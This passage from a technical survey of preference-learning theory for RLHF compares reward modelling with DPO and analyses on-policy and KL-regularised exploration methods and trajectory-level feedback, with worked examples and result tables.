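| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the ideal policy |
| Yes | No | Reward modelling finds the best policy in the class; DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the ideal policy; reward modelling may not |
| No | No | Equal if the classes correspond; otherwise either can be better |

In the second row, a learner with a reward model recovers the true reward and then searches the class for the policy that scores highest under it. DPO instead searches for the policy whose implied reward best predicts the labels. When no policy in the class implies the true reward, the policy that best predicts the labels may not be the one that scores highest. In the third row, the reward model loses information that the policy could have represented.

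It isn't obvious which row describes a language model. Engineers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, which suggests the third row. InstructGPT, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi and colleagues argue that the second row is more common, because a reward model only has to judge finished text, while a policy has to choose each word fragment in view of everything that might follow it.

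A task in which the model outputs two word fragments makes the argument precise. The reward for the first fragment is linear in d features, of which only k matter. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but the policy's probabilities for the first fragment must also reflect the expected reward from the second, which can involve all d features. With n comparisons, a computationally efficient estimator gives the reward model a squared error of at most order √(k log d/n), while DPO's squared error is at least of order d/n.

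For d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants, the upper bound on the reward model's error is 0.03 and the lower bound on DPO's is 0.1. The DPO bound, of order d/n, falls faster as n grows, so the reward model's advantage is provable only up to about 1.1 million comparisons. An estimator that searches over sets of k features is slower to compute, but its error is of order k log d/n, which keeps a hundredfold advantage at any n. The proof also fixes the weights for the second fragment at their true values, and ordinary reward model training does not explicitly search for sparse weights. The theorem therefore shows how a gap can arise, but not how large it is in practice.

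Their experiments were small. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about the quality or safety of replies, and another network supplied the true reward. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model began to learn more from them than DPO's implied reward did.

### What fresh comparisons add

In the last row of the table, when the two classes correspond, DPO can beat both offline methods if the learner may collect new comparisons. Samples from the current policy concentrate the fit on replies that the policy produces. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that fresh samples can also help when the policy class is correct. In each round of their algorithm, the learner draws pairs of replies from its current policy, has them labelled and reruns DPO on the new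 batch, always with the original base model as π₀.

Here the aim is to recover the ideal policy under the penalty, and ε measures the distance between the estimated and true policy weights. Let R be the largest possible distance at the start, and C the worst coverage of the ideal policy by any policy within that distance. C is 1 for perfect coverage and can grow exponentially with R. Leaving out logarithms and factors for the features,

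- any method limited to comparisons of the base model's replies needs at least order C/ε² comparisons on the hardest problems,
- on-policy DPO needs order R²/ε² or C·log(R/ε), whichever is larger.

Each round brings the policy closer to the ideal one, which improves coverage and makes the next batch more informative. Suppose, for example, that coverage at distance r is e^(2r), and that a batch of n comparisons reduces the squared distance to R²e^(2r)/n. With R = 3.5 and batches of 10,000, the distance falls from 3.5 to 1.16, then 0.11, then 0.04. If the learner instead uses all 30,000 comparisons on the base model's replies, the distance falls only to 0.67.

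Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation in overhead, since the overhead from poor coverage grows with log(R/ε) instead of 1/ε². The total numbers of comparisons don't differ exponentially in ε, because both still grow like 1/ε². For small ε, their ratio is about C/R², which is 90 in the example.

A poor base model remains a problem even with fresh comparisons. The first batch still comes from the base model and needs about C comparisons, so the learner has little to learn from if that model almost never writes a good reply. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards are bounded, because otherwise the curvature constant κ returns.

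Choosing the data better can avoid most of the extra comparisons that poor coverage requires. A second algorithm draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which the learner calculates beforehand so that the replies vary in every feature. Two rounds and about dR²/ε² comparisons are then enough, whatever the value of C. However, the calculation has to go through every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open how to avoid this. The fixed distribution may also include replies that the base model would rarely write, so someone would have to produce them.

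In their experiments, reward models supplied the labels. On a summarisation task, a 1.4-billion-parameter model improved in each of five on-policy rounds. When they instead trained the same model for five passes over the first round's data, it stopped improving early and then got worse. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat and measured how often a judge preferred its replies to those of GPT-4 Turbo, after correcting for length.

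| Training | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| DPO, three passes over a fixed dataset | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of fresh labels. On-policy training used a new set of labels in every round, so it ended with three times as many as the fixed dataset in the chat test and five times as many in the summarisation test. Some of the improvement may come from having more labels. Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold reduction in comparisons, which is better evidence that freshness helps, although their method also chose its pairs by uncertainty.

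## What does the penalty for leaving the base model change?

DPO and the standard pipeline both penalize the policy for moving away from the base model. Most of the regret bounds so far ignore this penalty. Analyses that include it get regret of order log T instead of √T, and offline sample complexity of order 1/ε instead of 1/ε². But these rates measure the shortfall from the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty, rather than from the one that maximizes reward alone.

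### The penalised objective

Let s(π) be the average reward of policy π and π₀ the base model. The penalised value of π is

J(π) = s(π) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

If there are many prompts, both terms are averages over them. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π favours replies that the base model rarely writes. A large η means a weak penalty.

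The best policy is the one in the formula behind DPO. With Z = Σ_y π₀(y) exp(ηr(y)), it is

π_η(y) = π₀(y) exp(ηr(y)) / Z.

To derive it, solve for r(y), as DPO does, and substitute the result for the reward in J. Then π₀ cancels, which leaves

J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_η).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_η. So π_η is optimal, with value (1/η) log Z, and any other policy's value is lower by exactly KL(π ‖ π_η)/η.

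In the DPO example, suppose the rewards of A, B and C are halved to 1, 0.5 and 0, and η is doubled to 2. The base model still gives each reply a probability of one third, and the optimal policy still gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.79 and a value of 0.65 after the penalty. The base model has no penalty and a value of 0.50. The policy "always A" has no regret in the ordinary sense, but its penalty of (log 3)/2 = 0.55 reduces its value to 0.45, so it is worse than the base model under this objective.

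### Greedy sampling

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then exp(ηr) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does Z. The optimal policy for any candidate reward therefore gives every reply between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its base probability. With η = 2 and three replies that are equally likely under the base model, each keeps a probability of at least 4.5%.

An ordinary learner that always plays the option it rates best can fail permanently, because one unlucky loss may lead it to drop the best option and never try it again. A learner that always plays the penalised optimum for its current estimate never drops an option, so it keeps collecting the data that would correct a mistake.

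Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, turned this into an algorithm with four steps per round:

1. Draw a prompt, one reply from the current policy and one from the base model.
2. Ask the judge which reply is better.
3. Refit the reward to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Make the penalised optimum for the fitted reward the next policy.

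The learner takes its estimate at face value, with no exploration bonus or confidence set. If the true reward is one of N candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

regret ≤ O( exp(η) · d · log(NT/δ) ),

where d is the eluder dimension. (For linear rewards, their version of d itself grows like log T, so the bound is closer to log² T.) Two groups, led by Heyang Zhao and Qingyue Zhao, had already reached logarithmic regret and 1/ε sample complexity, but with optimism online and pessimism offline. Wu and colleagues also prove both rates for preferences that no reward explains.

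### Why errors count squared

The main step of the proof bounds the regret by the square of the estimation error. Let r̂ be the fitted reward, r* the true one and Δ = r̂ − r* the error. Moving gradually from r* to r̂ moves the policy from the true optimum to the learner's policy. The penalised value is flat at its peak, so the first small step costs almost nothing. Adding up the cost of the whole move gives

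shortfall = ηγ · Var_π′(Δ) ≤ η · E_π′[(r̂ − r*)²],

where γ is between 0 and 1 and π′ is the penalised optimum for a reward between r* and r̂. The variance ignores any constant added to the reward, which comparisons can't determine anyway.

In the example, suppose the learner estimates the rewards as 0.9, 0.6 and 0 instead of 1, 0.5 and 0. Its policy then falls short by 0.008. Halving both errors reduces the shortfall to 0.0019, about a quarter as much.

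The policy π′ is not the one that generated the data, but both stay within a factor exp(η) of the base model. A small error on the data therefore implies a small error under π′, though the bound grows by a factor exponential in η. After t comparisons the mean squared error is of order (log N)/t, and summing 1/t over T rounds gives order log T. The usual analysis sums the error itself instead of its square, and summing 1/√t gives order √T.

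The same step gives the offline result. With a coverage coefficient C, here the largest ratio between how often the base model and the dataset produce a pair of replies, a learner finds a policy within ε of the penalised optimum from

n ≥ 6η · exp(2η + 1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε comparisons.

If the replies come from the base model, the coverage coefficient C is about 1. With a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.05, η = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is then about 3 million comparisons. Halving ε doubles this number instead of quadrupling it, while raising η to 5 increases it to 3 billion. Greedy learning still needs good coverage. In the earlier dataset, the reply with one lucky win appears in only one of 1,001 comparisons, so C is very large.

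The logarithmic regret counts only the current policy. The base model also writes a reply in every round, and in the example its value is 0.15 too low. Under the earlier definition, which counts both policies, regret would therefore grow in proportion to T. Drawing both replies from the current policy avoids this, and the argument about ratios still works, but with a larger power of exp(η).

In simulations by Wu and colleagues with six possible replies and η = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher cumulative regret than optimistic methods. The simulations did not vary η, so they don't test the exponential factor.

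### Learning only which reply is best

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even logarithmic regret understates how fast greedy methods learn. Penalised regret reaches zero only when every probability is right, but an engineer who uses the reward model just to pick the top-ranked reply needs only that reply to be right. Kang proves that, by this measure, the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a constant however long it runs, and offline learning needs only on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons.

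The proof assumes that under every candidate reward, the best reply to each prompt scores at least a fixed margin above the others. Picking the wrong reply then requires an estimation error of at least a certain size, and the chance of such an error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. These chances add up to a finite total over all rounds.

The margin assumption is very strong, though Kang calls the conditions minor and realistic, because it applies to every candidate reward and not just the true one. Suppose the candidates are all the weight vectors in a ball. Moving smoothly from a candidate that ranks A first to one that ranks B first passes through a tie, which the assumption forbids. The assumption can hold for such a class only if all candidates agree on the best reply to every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. The constant is also large. If centred rewards have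 absolute value at most b, the bound grows like exp(8ηb) for pairwise comparisons.

The simulations match the claim better than they match the theorem's assumptions. With six replies and η of 1, 2 or 3, the online learner's regret for its top choice was close to zero well before round 100. Offline, with up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than a curve proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.88 against 0.66, on a logarithmic scale). But Kang searched through 47 random problems to find one where the best reply always led by at least 0.2, and concedes that the fitted class includes a reward that rates all replies equally.

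### The distance to the unpenalised optimum

Someone who wants the highest reward must add the distance between the two targets. Let π* be the best policy without a penalty. Since π_η maximises J, J(π_η) is at least J(π*), and rearranging gives

s(π*) − s(π_η) ≤ [KL(π* ‖ π₀) − KL(π_η ‖ π₀)]/η ≤ KL(π* ‖ π₀)/η.

If π* always gives one reply, and the base model writes that reply with probability p, the limit on the gap is log(1/p)/η. In the example with η = 2, the limit is 0.55 and the actual gap is 0.21. A learner that played the penalised optimum from the start would have zero penalised regret, but over 10,000 episodes it would earn about 2,100 less reward than π*.

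Weakening the penalty closes the gap but inflates the exponential factor in the bound:

| η | Gap in average reward | Limit on the gap, (log 3)/η | exp(η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.22 | 148 |
| 10 | 0.0034 | 0.11 | 22,000 |
| 50 | below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.022 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The gap closes quickly here because there are only three replies and A is clearly the best. It can close much more slowly when many replies are almost equally good.

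The last row is closest to practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites the best penalty weights for InstructGPT as about 0.01 and 0.02, which means η is between 50 and 100. At those values, a bound containing exp(η) is too large to guarantee anything.

Strengthening the penalty, which means lowering η, can leave little to learn from comparisons. For rewards between 0 and 1, the base model is at most η/8 below the penalised optimum, so with η = 0.08 it is within 0.01 of that optimum before any comparisons are collected. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) makes the same point for episodes with many steps. Setting η in proportion to 1/H², where H is the number of steps, controls the exponential factor, but the base model may then already be accurate enough.

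*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a better bound for bandits with K options. Regret is of order ηK log² T when η is at most √(T/K), and of order √(KT log T) when η is larger. With η = 50, the logarithmic regime starts after 7,500 rounds for three options and after 2.5 billion rounds for a million options.

Whether a bound grows linearly or exponentially in η determines what it implies for ordinary reward. Let D = KL(π* ‖ π₀). The linear bound gives a total shortfall of at most about ηK log² T + TD/η. Choosing η to balance the two terms makes this of order √(KTD) log T, which restores the √T rate. With the exponential bound, η must stay below about log T to keep the first term from exceeding T. The second term is then at least about TD/log T, so halving the bound on the average shortfall requires squaring the number of episodes, for example from 10,000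 to 100 million.

In simulations from *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), regret followed a log T curve at η = 0.01 and a √T curve at η = 1,000. As η increased, total regret after 10,000 rounds first grew in proportion to η and then levelled off.

### Searching beyond the base model

A weak penalty lets the policy move far from the base model, but the learner first has to find better replies. Suppose the base model writes the best reply with probability exp(−η/8). Always giving that reply incurs a penalty of only 1/8, which a higher reward can easily outweigh. At η = 100, though, the base model writes it about once in 270,000 attempts.

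Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can make online DPO fail. Online DPO draws both replies from its current policy and refits after every comparison. On a problem with just two replies, all its policies can stay at least 1/8 below the penalised optimum for ½ exp(η/8) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at η = 100. The same holds for DPO on a fixed dataset. Some exponential dependence on η is therefore real, not just the result of a loose proof, for methods that rely on the policy's own randomness to explore.

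Their algorithm, XPO, compares a reply from the current policy with one from the base model. It then fits the next policy by minimising DPO's loss plus

α · Σᵢ log π(yᵢ′),

where yᵢ′ is the base model's reply in round i and α sets the strength of exploration. This extra term lowers the probability of replies that the base model already writes.

The term works as a form of optimism. The penalised optimum satisfies (1/η) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y) − V, where V = (1/η) log Z is the best achievable value. If a policy gives the base model's replies low probability, the left side is small for those replies, which implies that V is high and that much better replies exist elsewhere. So XPO chooses a policy that fits the labels well and also implies a high achievable value.

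Let R be the range of the rewards. If the policy class contains the penalised optimum, XPO's best policy after T rounds has a shortfall of order

(R + V_max) · exp(2R) · √(C_cov log(|Π|/δ)/T),

up to logarithms. V_max limits the rewards that policies in the class Π can imply, and C_cov is the coverability from the earlier bound of Chen, Jia and colleagues, now for whole replies. In the two-reply problem it is at most 2, however rarely the base model writes the better reply. Since exp(η) doesn't appear, η can grow with T, and the bound then also covers ordinary reward.

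XPO does not achieve the fast rate, because the number of comparisons it needs grows like 1/ε². The extra term also makes the fitting problem non-convex unless the penalty is strong, so no known method is guaranteed to solve it efficiently. Xie and colleagues did not test either point, as their paper is purely theoretical.

### The exponential in the reward range

The curvature constant still puts a factor of exp(2R) in XPO's bound, and this becomes exp(4R) in the number of comparisons needed. Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on R intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and note that every earlier guarantee has it. This left open whether any online method could stay efficient when rewards differ widely, for instance on questions with a single correct answer.

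*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the choice of reply to compare against. Suppose the base model's reply has reward 0, the current policy's has 8 and the best has 10. Against the base model's reply, the current policy's loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the best about once in 22,000, so telling them apart takes thousands of labels. If the two are compared directly, the best reply beats the current policy's 88% of the time.

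The SE-POPO algorithm improves the opponent over about R stages. The first opponent is the base model, and each opponent stays fixed for one stage. During a stage, the learner compares its own replies with the opponent's and refits with a bonus for policies that might win more often, rather than policies that might earn more reward. At the end of the stage, the learner's policy becomes the next opponent.

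The proof has two parts:

- While the opponent is much worse than the best reply, the best reply beats it almost always. The learner finds a policy that wins nearly as often, which must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. About R such improvements bring the opponent close to the best.
- Once the learner's reply leads the opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability. A small preference regret then implies a small score regret, without an exponential factor.

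The total number of comparisons is of order dR⁷ log N/ε², where ε is the shortfall in ordinary reward. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, while exp(4R) is about 500 million. The exponential factor therefore comes from choosing the wrong comparisons, not from the Bradley-Terry model itself.

The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features and that the divergence between the best policy and the base model is bounded. Assuming linear win probabilities differs from assuming linear rewards, because the logistic function that converts rewards to win probabilities is nonlinear. Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general classes.

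They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with each method and used another network as the judge. They left part of the bonus out of their version of SE-POPO to make it faster.

| Measure after three rounds | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts, training judge | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, training judge | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
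| Length-corrected win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average reply length on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO leads on every measure of quality, but only by about a point or less when the training judge scores the replies. Its bonus also encourages longer replies, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The gains are much smaller than one might expect from the difference between R⁷ and exp(4R), perhaps because most ordinary chat prompts have no single correct answer.

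A second experiment tests the choice of opponent more directly. When iterative DPO drew both replies from its latest policy, its average reward rose from −3.35 after two rounds to −0.02 after three. When one reply came from the base model, the average reward rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. The published table appears to swap the two final figures, since the accompanying text and the main results support the order given here. The win rates against the base model differed by less than two points because both versions beat this weak opponent nearly every time, leaving little room for a difference.

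### Comparing with the previous policy

Li and Yan show that earlier optimistic methods can fail even with three options and no prompts. Their first example concerns VPO, a method by Cen and colleagues that draws both replies from the current policy. One option has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. The learner may not try the good option at first and then remain optimistic about the other two. It keeps comparing those two, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one. With probability at least 0.16, it loses at least 0.5 per round for ½ exp(ηR) rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds when η = 10 and R = 1.

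The second example applies to XPO's way of sampling. Three replies have rewards 0, R and R − 2, and the base model almost always writes the worst one. Both good replies beat it nearly every time, so the learner can't tell them apart. If the base model writes each good reply with probability 1/M, the learner can lose at least 0.01 per round for M or ½ exp(R) rounds, whichever is smaller. This confirms that the exponential dependence comes from the sampling scheme, although the guaranteed loss is small and its probability is only guaranteed to be at least 1/64.

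Their remedy is to compare a reply from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and to measure optimism relative to the current policy. As the policy improves, so does its opponent. For a fixed set of options, regret is then of order

T^((1+η)/(1+2η)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of options, R and log T. This assumes that the base model does not strongly favour replies that people clearly dislike. The exponent is 0.67 at η = 1 and 0.505 at η = 50, and it approaches 1/2 as the penalty disappears.

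A strong penalty therefore slows learning in this bound, whereas it speeds learning in the bound for greedy sampling. The greedy-sampling bound is useful when η is small, because exp(η) is then small too, and this bound is useful when η is large, because its exponent is then close to 1/2. Li and Yan conjecture that removing every exponential factor inevitably slows the rate in T. They don't prove this, and their guarantee doesn't yet cover problems with prompts.

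### What the base model saves in computation

These exploration methods reduce the number of judgments, but the learner still has to generate replies. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count judgments and generated replies separately. Their learner receives numerical rewards, though they say their main algorithms extend readily to preferences. It can obtain replies only by sampling from the base model or from another policy in its class. Each policy in the class maximises a reward that is linear in d features, minus the penalty for leaving the base model.

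Coverage here is the largest ratio between the probability that the penalised optimum gives a reply and the probability that the base model gives it. Call this C*. It is at most exp(ηR), and a small value means that the base model already writes good replies fairly often. XPO can learn from order d²/ε² judgments whatever the value of C*. But Foster and colleagues prove that, for rewards with a range of 1 and d at least η³, any learner that uses far fewer judgments than there are possible replies must draw at least order

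min( C*, exp(η/2) ) samples.

In the proof, one good reply is hidden among a huge number of others. The learner can sample from the base model until that reply appears, which takes about C* samples, or it can search for a policy that favours the reply, where the number of directions to try is exponential in the dimension d. Choosing more cleverly which replies to have judged doesn't help, because the learner can't submit a reply it hasn't generated.

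The SpannerSampling algorithm shows that good coverage is also enough. In its first phase, it draws many pairs of replies from the base model but requests rewards only when the difference in their features lies in a poorly known direction, so the number of requests stays bounded however many pairs it draws. In the second phase, it repeatedly fits a reward estimate r̂, generates replies from a policy tilted towards high estimates, and requests their rewards. It generates each reply by drawing from the base model and accepting each draw with a probability proportional to exp(ηr̂), ignoring estimates in directions that the first phase did not cover.

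For ε below 1/η, the number of reward requests is of order ηR²d²/ε, so the rate is again the fast 1/ε, without an exponential factor. The amount of computation can still contain an exponential factor, since it grows in proportion to C* and with the square of the number of reward requests. After training, producing one reply from the final policy still takes about C* draws from the base model. If C* is a million, this is impractical for a chat system, though it might be worthwhile for a valuable proof.

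Part of this difficulty comes from treating the reply as a single choice. Suppose a good reply has 100 word fragments and the base model gives each correct fragment a probability of one half. It then writes the whole reply about once in 10³⁰ attempts, but needs only about two attempts to get each fragment right. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can rely on coverage of single fragments instead of whole replies if the optimal policy also has a simple form at every step. Without such structure, better exploration can reduce the number of human judgments, but it can't make up for a base model that almost never writes a good reply.

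## What changes when only whole trajectories are judged?

A judge who compares whole trajectories does not evaluate individual steps. If the return is a sum of per-step rewards, the learner has to infer H unknown rewards from their totals. Otherwise, there are no per-step rewards to infer, and the best policy may have to depend on what happened earlier in the episode. The two cases require different algorithms and differ in regret and sample efficiency.

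### Returns that are not sums

Take a task with two steps and two actions, left and right. The trajectory scores 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't, and the learner sees the same state at both steps. Suppose a reward f for the first action and a reward g for the second added up to this score. Then

- f(left) + g(left) = 1 and f(right) + g(right) = 1,
- f(left) + g(right) = 0 and f(right) + g(left) = 0.

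No such rewards exist, because adding the two equations in the first line gives 2 for the sum of all four rewards, while adding the two in the second line gives 0 for the same sum.

The result depends on what the state records. If the second state included the first action, the reward at the second step could depend on whether the two actions match, and the return would be Markovian. Any return becomes Markovian if the state is the whole history, because the reward at the last step can then equal the entire score. Text generation works this way, since its state is the text so far. But the number of states becomes huge. With 10 ordinary states and 2 actions, there are 1.6 million possible histories at the fifth step.

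In the matching task, "always left" is a perfect policy and needs no memory. Memory can become necessary when the task involves chance. Suppose a light shows red or green at random and then goes out, and the learner must press the button of the same colour in the dark. Any policy based only on the current state is right half the time, while one that also uses the light's earlier colour can always be right. A learner limited to memoryless policies therefore loses 0.5 per episode on average, so its regret grows in proportion to T. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) proves that any method restricted to memoryless policies can fail in this way.

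### Counting policies that remember

A deterministic policy with memory picks an action for every possible history. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, there are about 1.7 million histories of all lengths, so the number of such policies has about 507,000 digits. If policies can use only the current state and step, the number of policies has 16 digits.

Regret proofs usually need an estimate to hold for all policies at once. The simplest way to ensure this is a union bound, which makes the regret bound grow with the logarithm of the number of policies. For policies with memory, even this logarithm grows exponentially with H. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid the exponential growth with a covering argument. They consider only policies that are optimal for some score of the assumed form, and they treat policies with nearly equal values as a single policy. The logarithm of the resulting count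 is polynomial in the size of the problem.

For unknown dynamics, they borrow the main lemma from *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021). An error in the estimated dynamics at one step matters only through what the policy would go on to earn from each possible next state. After any given history, those values form a list of S numbers, however complicated the policy is. Covering all such lists finely contributes a logarithm of order S, up to log factors, plus a term of order H log(SAH). In the example, the two terms total about 170 after 10,000 episodes, compared with 1.2 million for a union bound over the policies themselves.

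One step of the published proof by Pacchiano and colleagues divides the failure probability among only A^S policies, the number of rules that choose an action from the current state alone. This leaves out policies with memory, but the borrowed lemma used in this step has a version that holds for all of them at once, so the gap looks fixable.

A covering argument limits the data the learner needs, but it doesn't make the best policy easier to compute. Chen, Zhong and colleagues describe their algorithm, PbOP, as "computationally inefficient due to non-Markovian feedback". Dynamic programming stores one value for each state and step, the best expected score from there on. In the task with the light, pressing red in the dark room has no single value, because it is worth 1 after a red light and 0 after a green one. The learner needs a separate value for each history, so the table grows exponentially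 with H.

### One label per episode

Chatterji and colleagues study a simpler kind of feedback. The learner runs one trajectory per episode and observes only whether that trajectory succeeded. The probability of success is σ(⟨w*, φ(τ)⟩), with the same trajectory features and logistic curve as before, and the goal is to maximize the number of successes.

In each episode the learner estimates the weights and the dynamics much as Pacchiano and colleagues do. It then plays the policy with the highest optimistic success rate, which is the estimate plus one bonus for uncertain weights and another for rarely tried actions. If the features have length at most 1 and the weights length at most W, then for large T

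regret ≤ Õ( [ H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)·(d³ + W^(3/2)) ] √T ).

With a numerical reward at every step, the best possible regret is of order √(HSAT). The largest increase over this usually comes from d³, which is 1,000 for 10 features. Kausik and colleagues later reduced the whole term for learning the labels to order d, although their stated bound doesn't show how it depends on the slope of the link function.

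Chatterji and colleagues point out that the best policy may need memory even if the features are sums over steps, because the success probability is a nonlinear function of the sum. Suppose the score so far is −3 or +3 with equal chance, and the learner reaches the same state either way. It can play safe, which adds nothing, or gamble, which adds or subtracts 2 with equal chance.

| Score so far | Success rate if safe | Success rate after gambling |
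|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 13.8% |
| +3 | 95.3% | 86.2% |

The best policy gambles only when it is behind, as a losing football team does near the end of a match. It succeeds 54.5% of the time, while every policy that ignores the score so far succeeds 50% of the time. Pacchiano and colleagues measure regret by the average score, which the gamble does not change, so under their measure a policy never needs memory when features are summed. Whether a policy needs memory therefore depends on the objective as well as on the judge.

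When the features are sums over steps, planning is much easier because the history matters only through the running score. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient dynamic programming algorithm for this case. It requires that features from different steps don't overlap and that some policy makes progress in every direction of feature space. The algorithm's regret is sublinear but grows somewhat faster than √T.

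### Sums of which only the total is visible

Now suppose the return is a sum of per-step rewards and the objective is its average. Memory is no longer needed, but the learner still has to divide each total among the steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues bound the cost in terms of coverability. Write p_h^π(s, a) for the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. Then

C_cov = min over μ₁, …, μ_H of the largest ratio p_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a),

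where each μ_h is a probability distribution over states and actions, and the largest ratio is over all steps, candidate policies, states and actions. The learner doesn't need to know the best μ. With S states and A actions, C_cov is at most SA, because μ can be uniform.

For text, coverability depends heavily on the candidate policies. If a reply has 20 steps with two possible word fragments at each, there are about a million possible replies. If every policy is a candidate, then for each reply there is a candidate that always produces it, so C_cov is also about a million. But if no candidate produces any reply more than 50 times as often as the base model does, C_cov is at most 50, because μ can be the base model's distribution.

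The learner assigns credit by switching policies mid-episode. In episode h of each H-episode round, it follows its current policy for h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. Switching one step later changes the average total only through the action at that step and its consequences, so the totals contain information about each step separately. If d measures the size of the function classes and the total return lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs on the order of C_cov·dH²/ε² rounds. With H episodes per round, this gives the earlier bound of C_cov·dH³/ε² episodes. That is within a factor of about H of the bound for a standard algorithm that sees every reward.

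The version for preferences has the same form, but its hidden constant can be very large. The proof contains the factor 4e^(2β)/β², where β is again the multiplier inside the logistic curve. This factor is about 30 at β = 1 and about 19 million at β = 10.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* shows that a learner who sees only the total reward of each trajectory in a fixed dataset needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, if each step can earn up to 1 and the data cover the best policy well. This is H times as many as with a reward at every step, and no method can improve on the H⁴/ε² rate by more than logarithmic factors. The lower bound comes from a problem with deterministic dynamics and only two actions, so neither exploration nor unknown dynamics causes the extra factor of H.

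A rough calculation explains the exponent. A label between 0 and H can have noise of order H, so n labels determine each step's contribution to within about H/√n. Over H steps these errors can add up to H²/√n, so about H⁴/ε² labels are enough to bring the total error down to ε. The exponent looks worse than the H³ of Chen, Jia and colleagues only because the scales differ. Rescaling the total return to between 0 and 1 changes H⁴/ε² to H²/ε².

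### An exponential gap with two steps

Seeing only totals can be much more expensive when the learner relies on the form of the rewards instead of on coverability. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct a task with two steps in which the rewards depend on a hidden direction v in d dimensions. The learner first picks a direction a from a large set, which takes it to a state labelled a. Its second action has no effect. Let x be the inner product of a and v, which is 1 if the guess is right and at most 2/3 otherwise. The rewards are

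- (1 + x + max(x − 2/3, 0))/3 at the first step,
- (1 − x)/3 at the second.

The terms in x cancel in the total, except when the guess is exactly right.

| Guess | x | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | −0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Better | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Right | 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

A learner that sees both rewards can calculate x from the second one after every guess. Since x is linear in v, this is an ordinary linear bandit problem, and about d²/ε² episodes are enough. A learner that sees only totals gets the same average for every wrong guess, so it can do little better than try the directions one by one, and there can be as many as 1.5^(d/2) of them. For d = 200 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 4 × 10¹⁷ directions, compared with 4 million episodes for the learner that sees both rewards. Comparisons don't help, because a judge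 who sees two wrong guesses picks between them at random.

This doesn't contradict the H³ bound, because each direction leads to its own state, so C_cov equals the number of directions, which is exponential in d. The example does show a limit of structural assumptions. Each reward alone is easy to learn, because the first rises steadily with x and the second falls steadily, but their sum is flat almost everywhere. If both rewards were exactly linear in known features, their sum would be linear too and the gap would disappear.

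### Why fitting the reward first can fail

Chen, Jia and colleagues show that fitting per-step rewards to the totals and then using them in a standard exploration algorithm can go wrong. Their example has two steps, one state at each step and two actions, X and Y. The first action makes no difference, and there are two candidate reward functions.

| Second action | Total under the true rewards | Total under the rival rewards |
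|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0 + 0.38 = 0.38 |
| Y | 0.20 + 0.19 = 0.39 | 0 + 0.39 = 0.39 |

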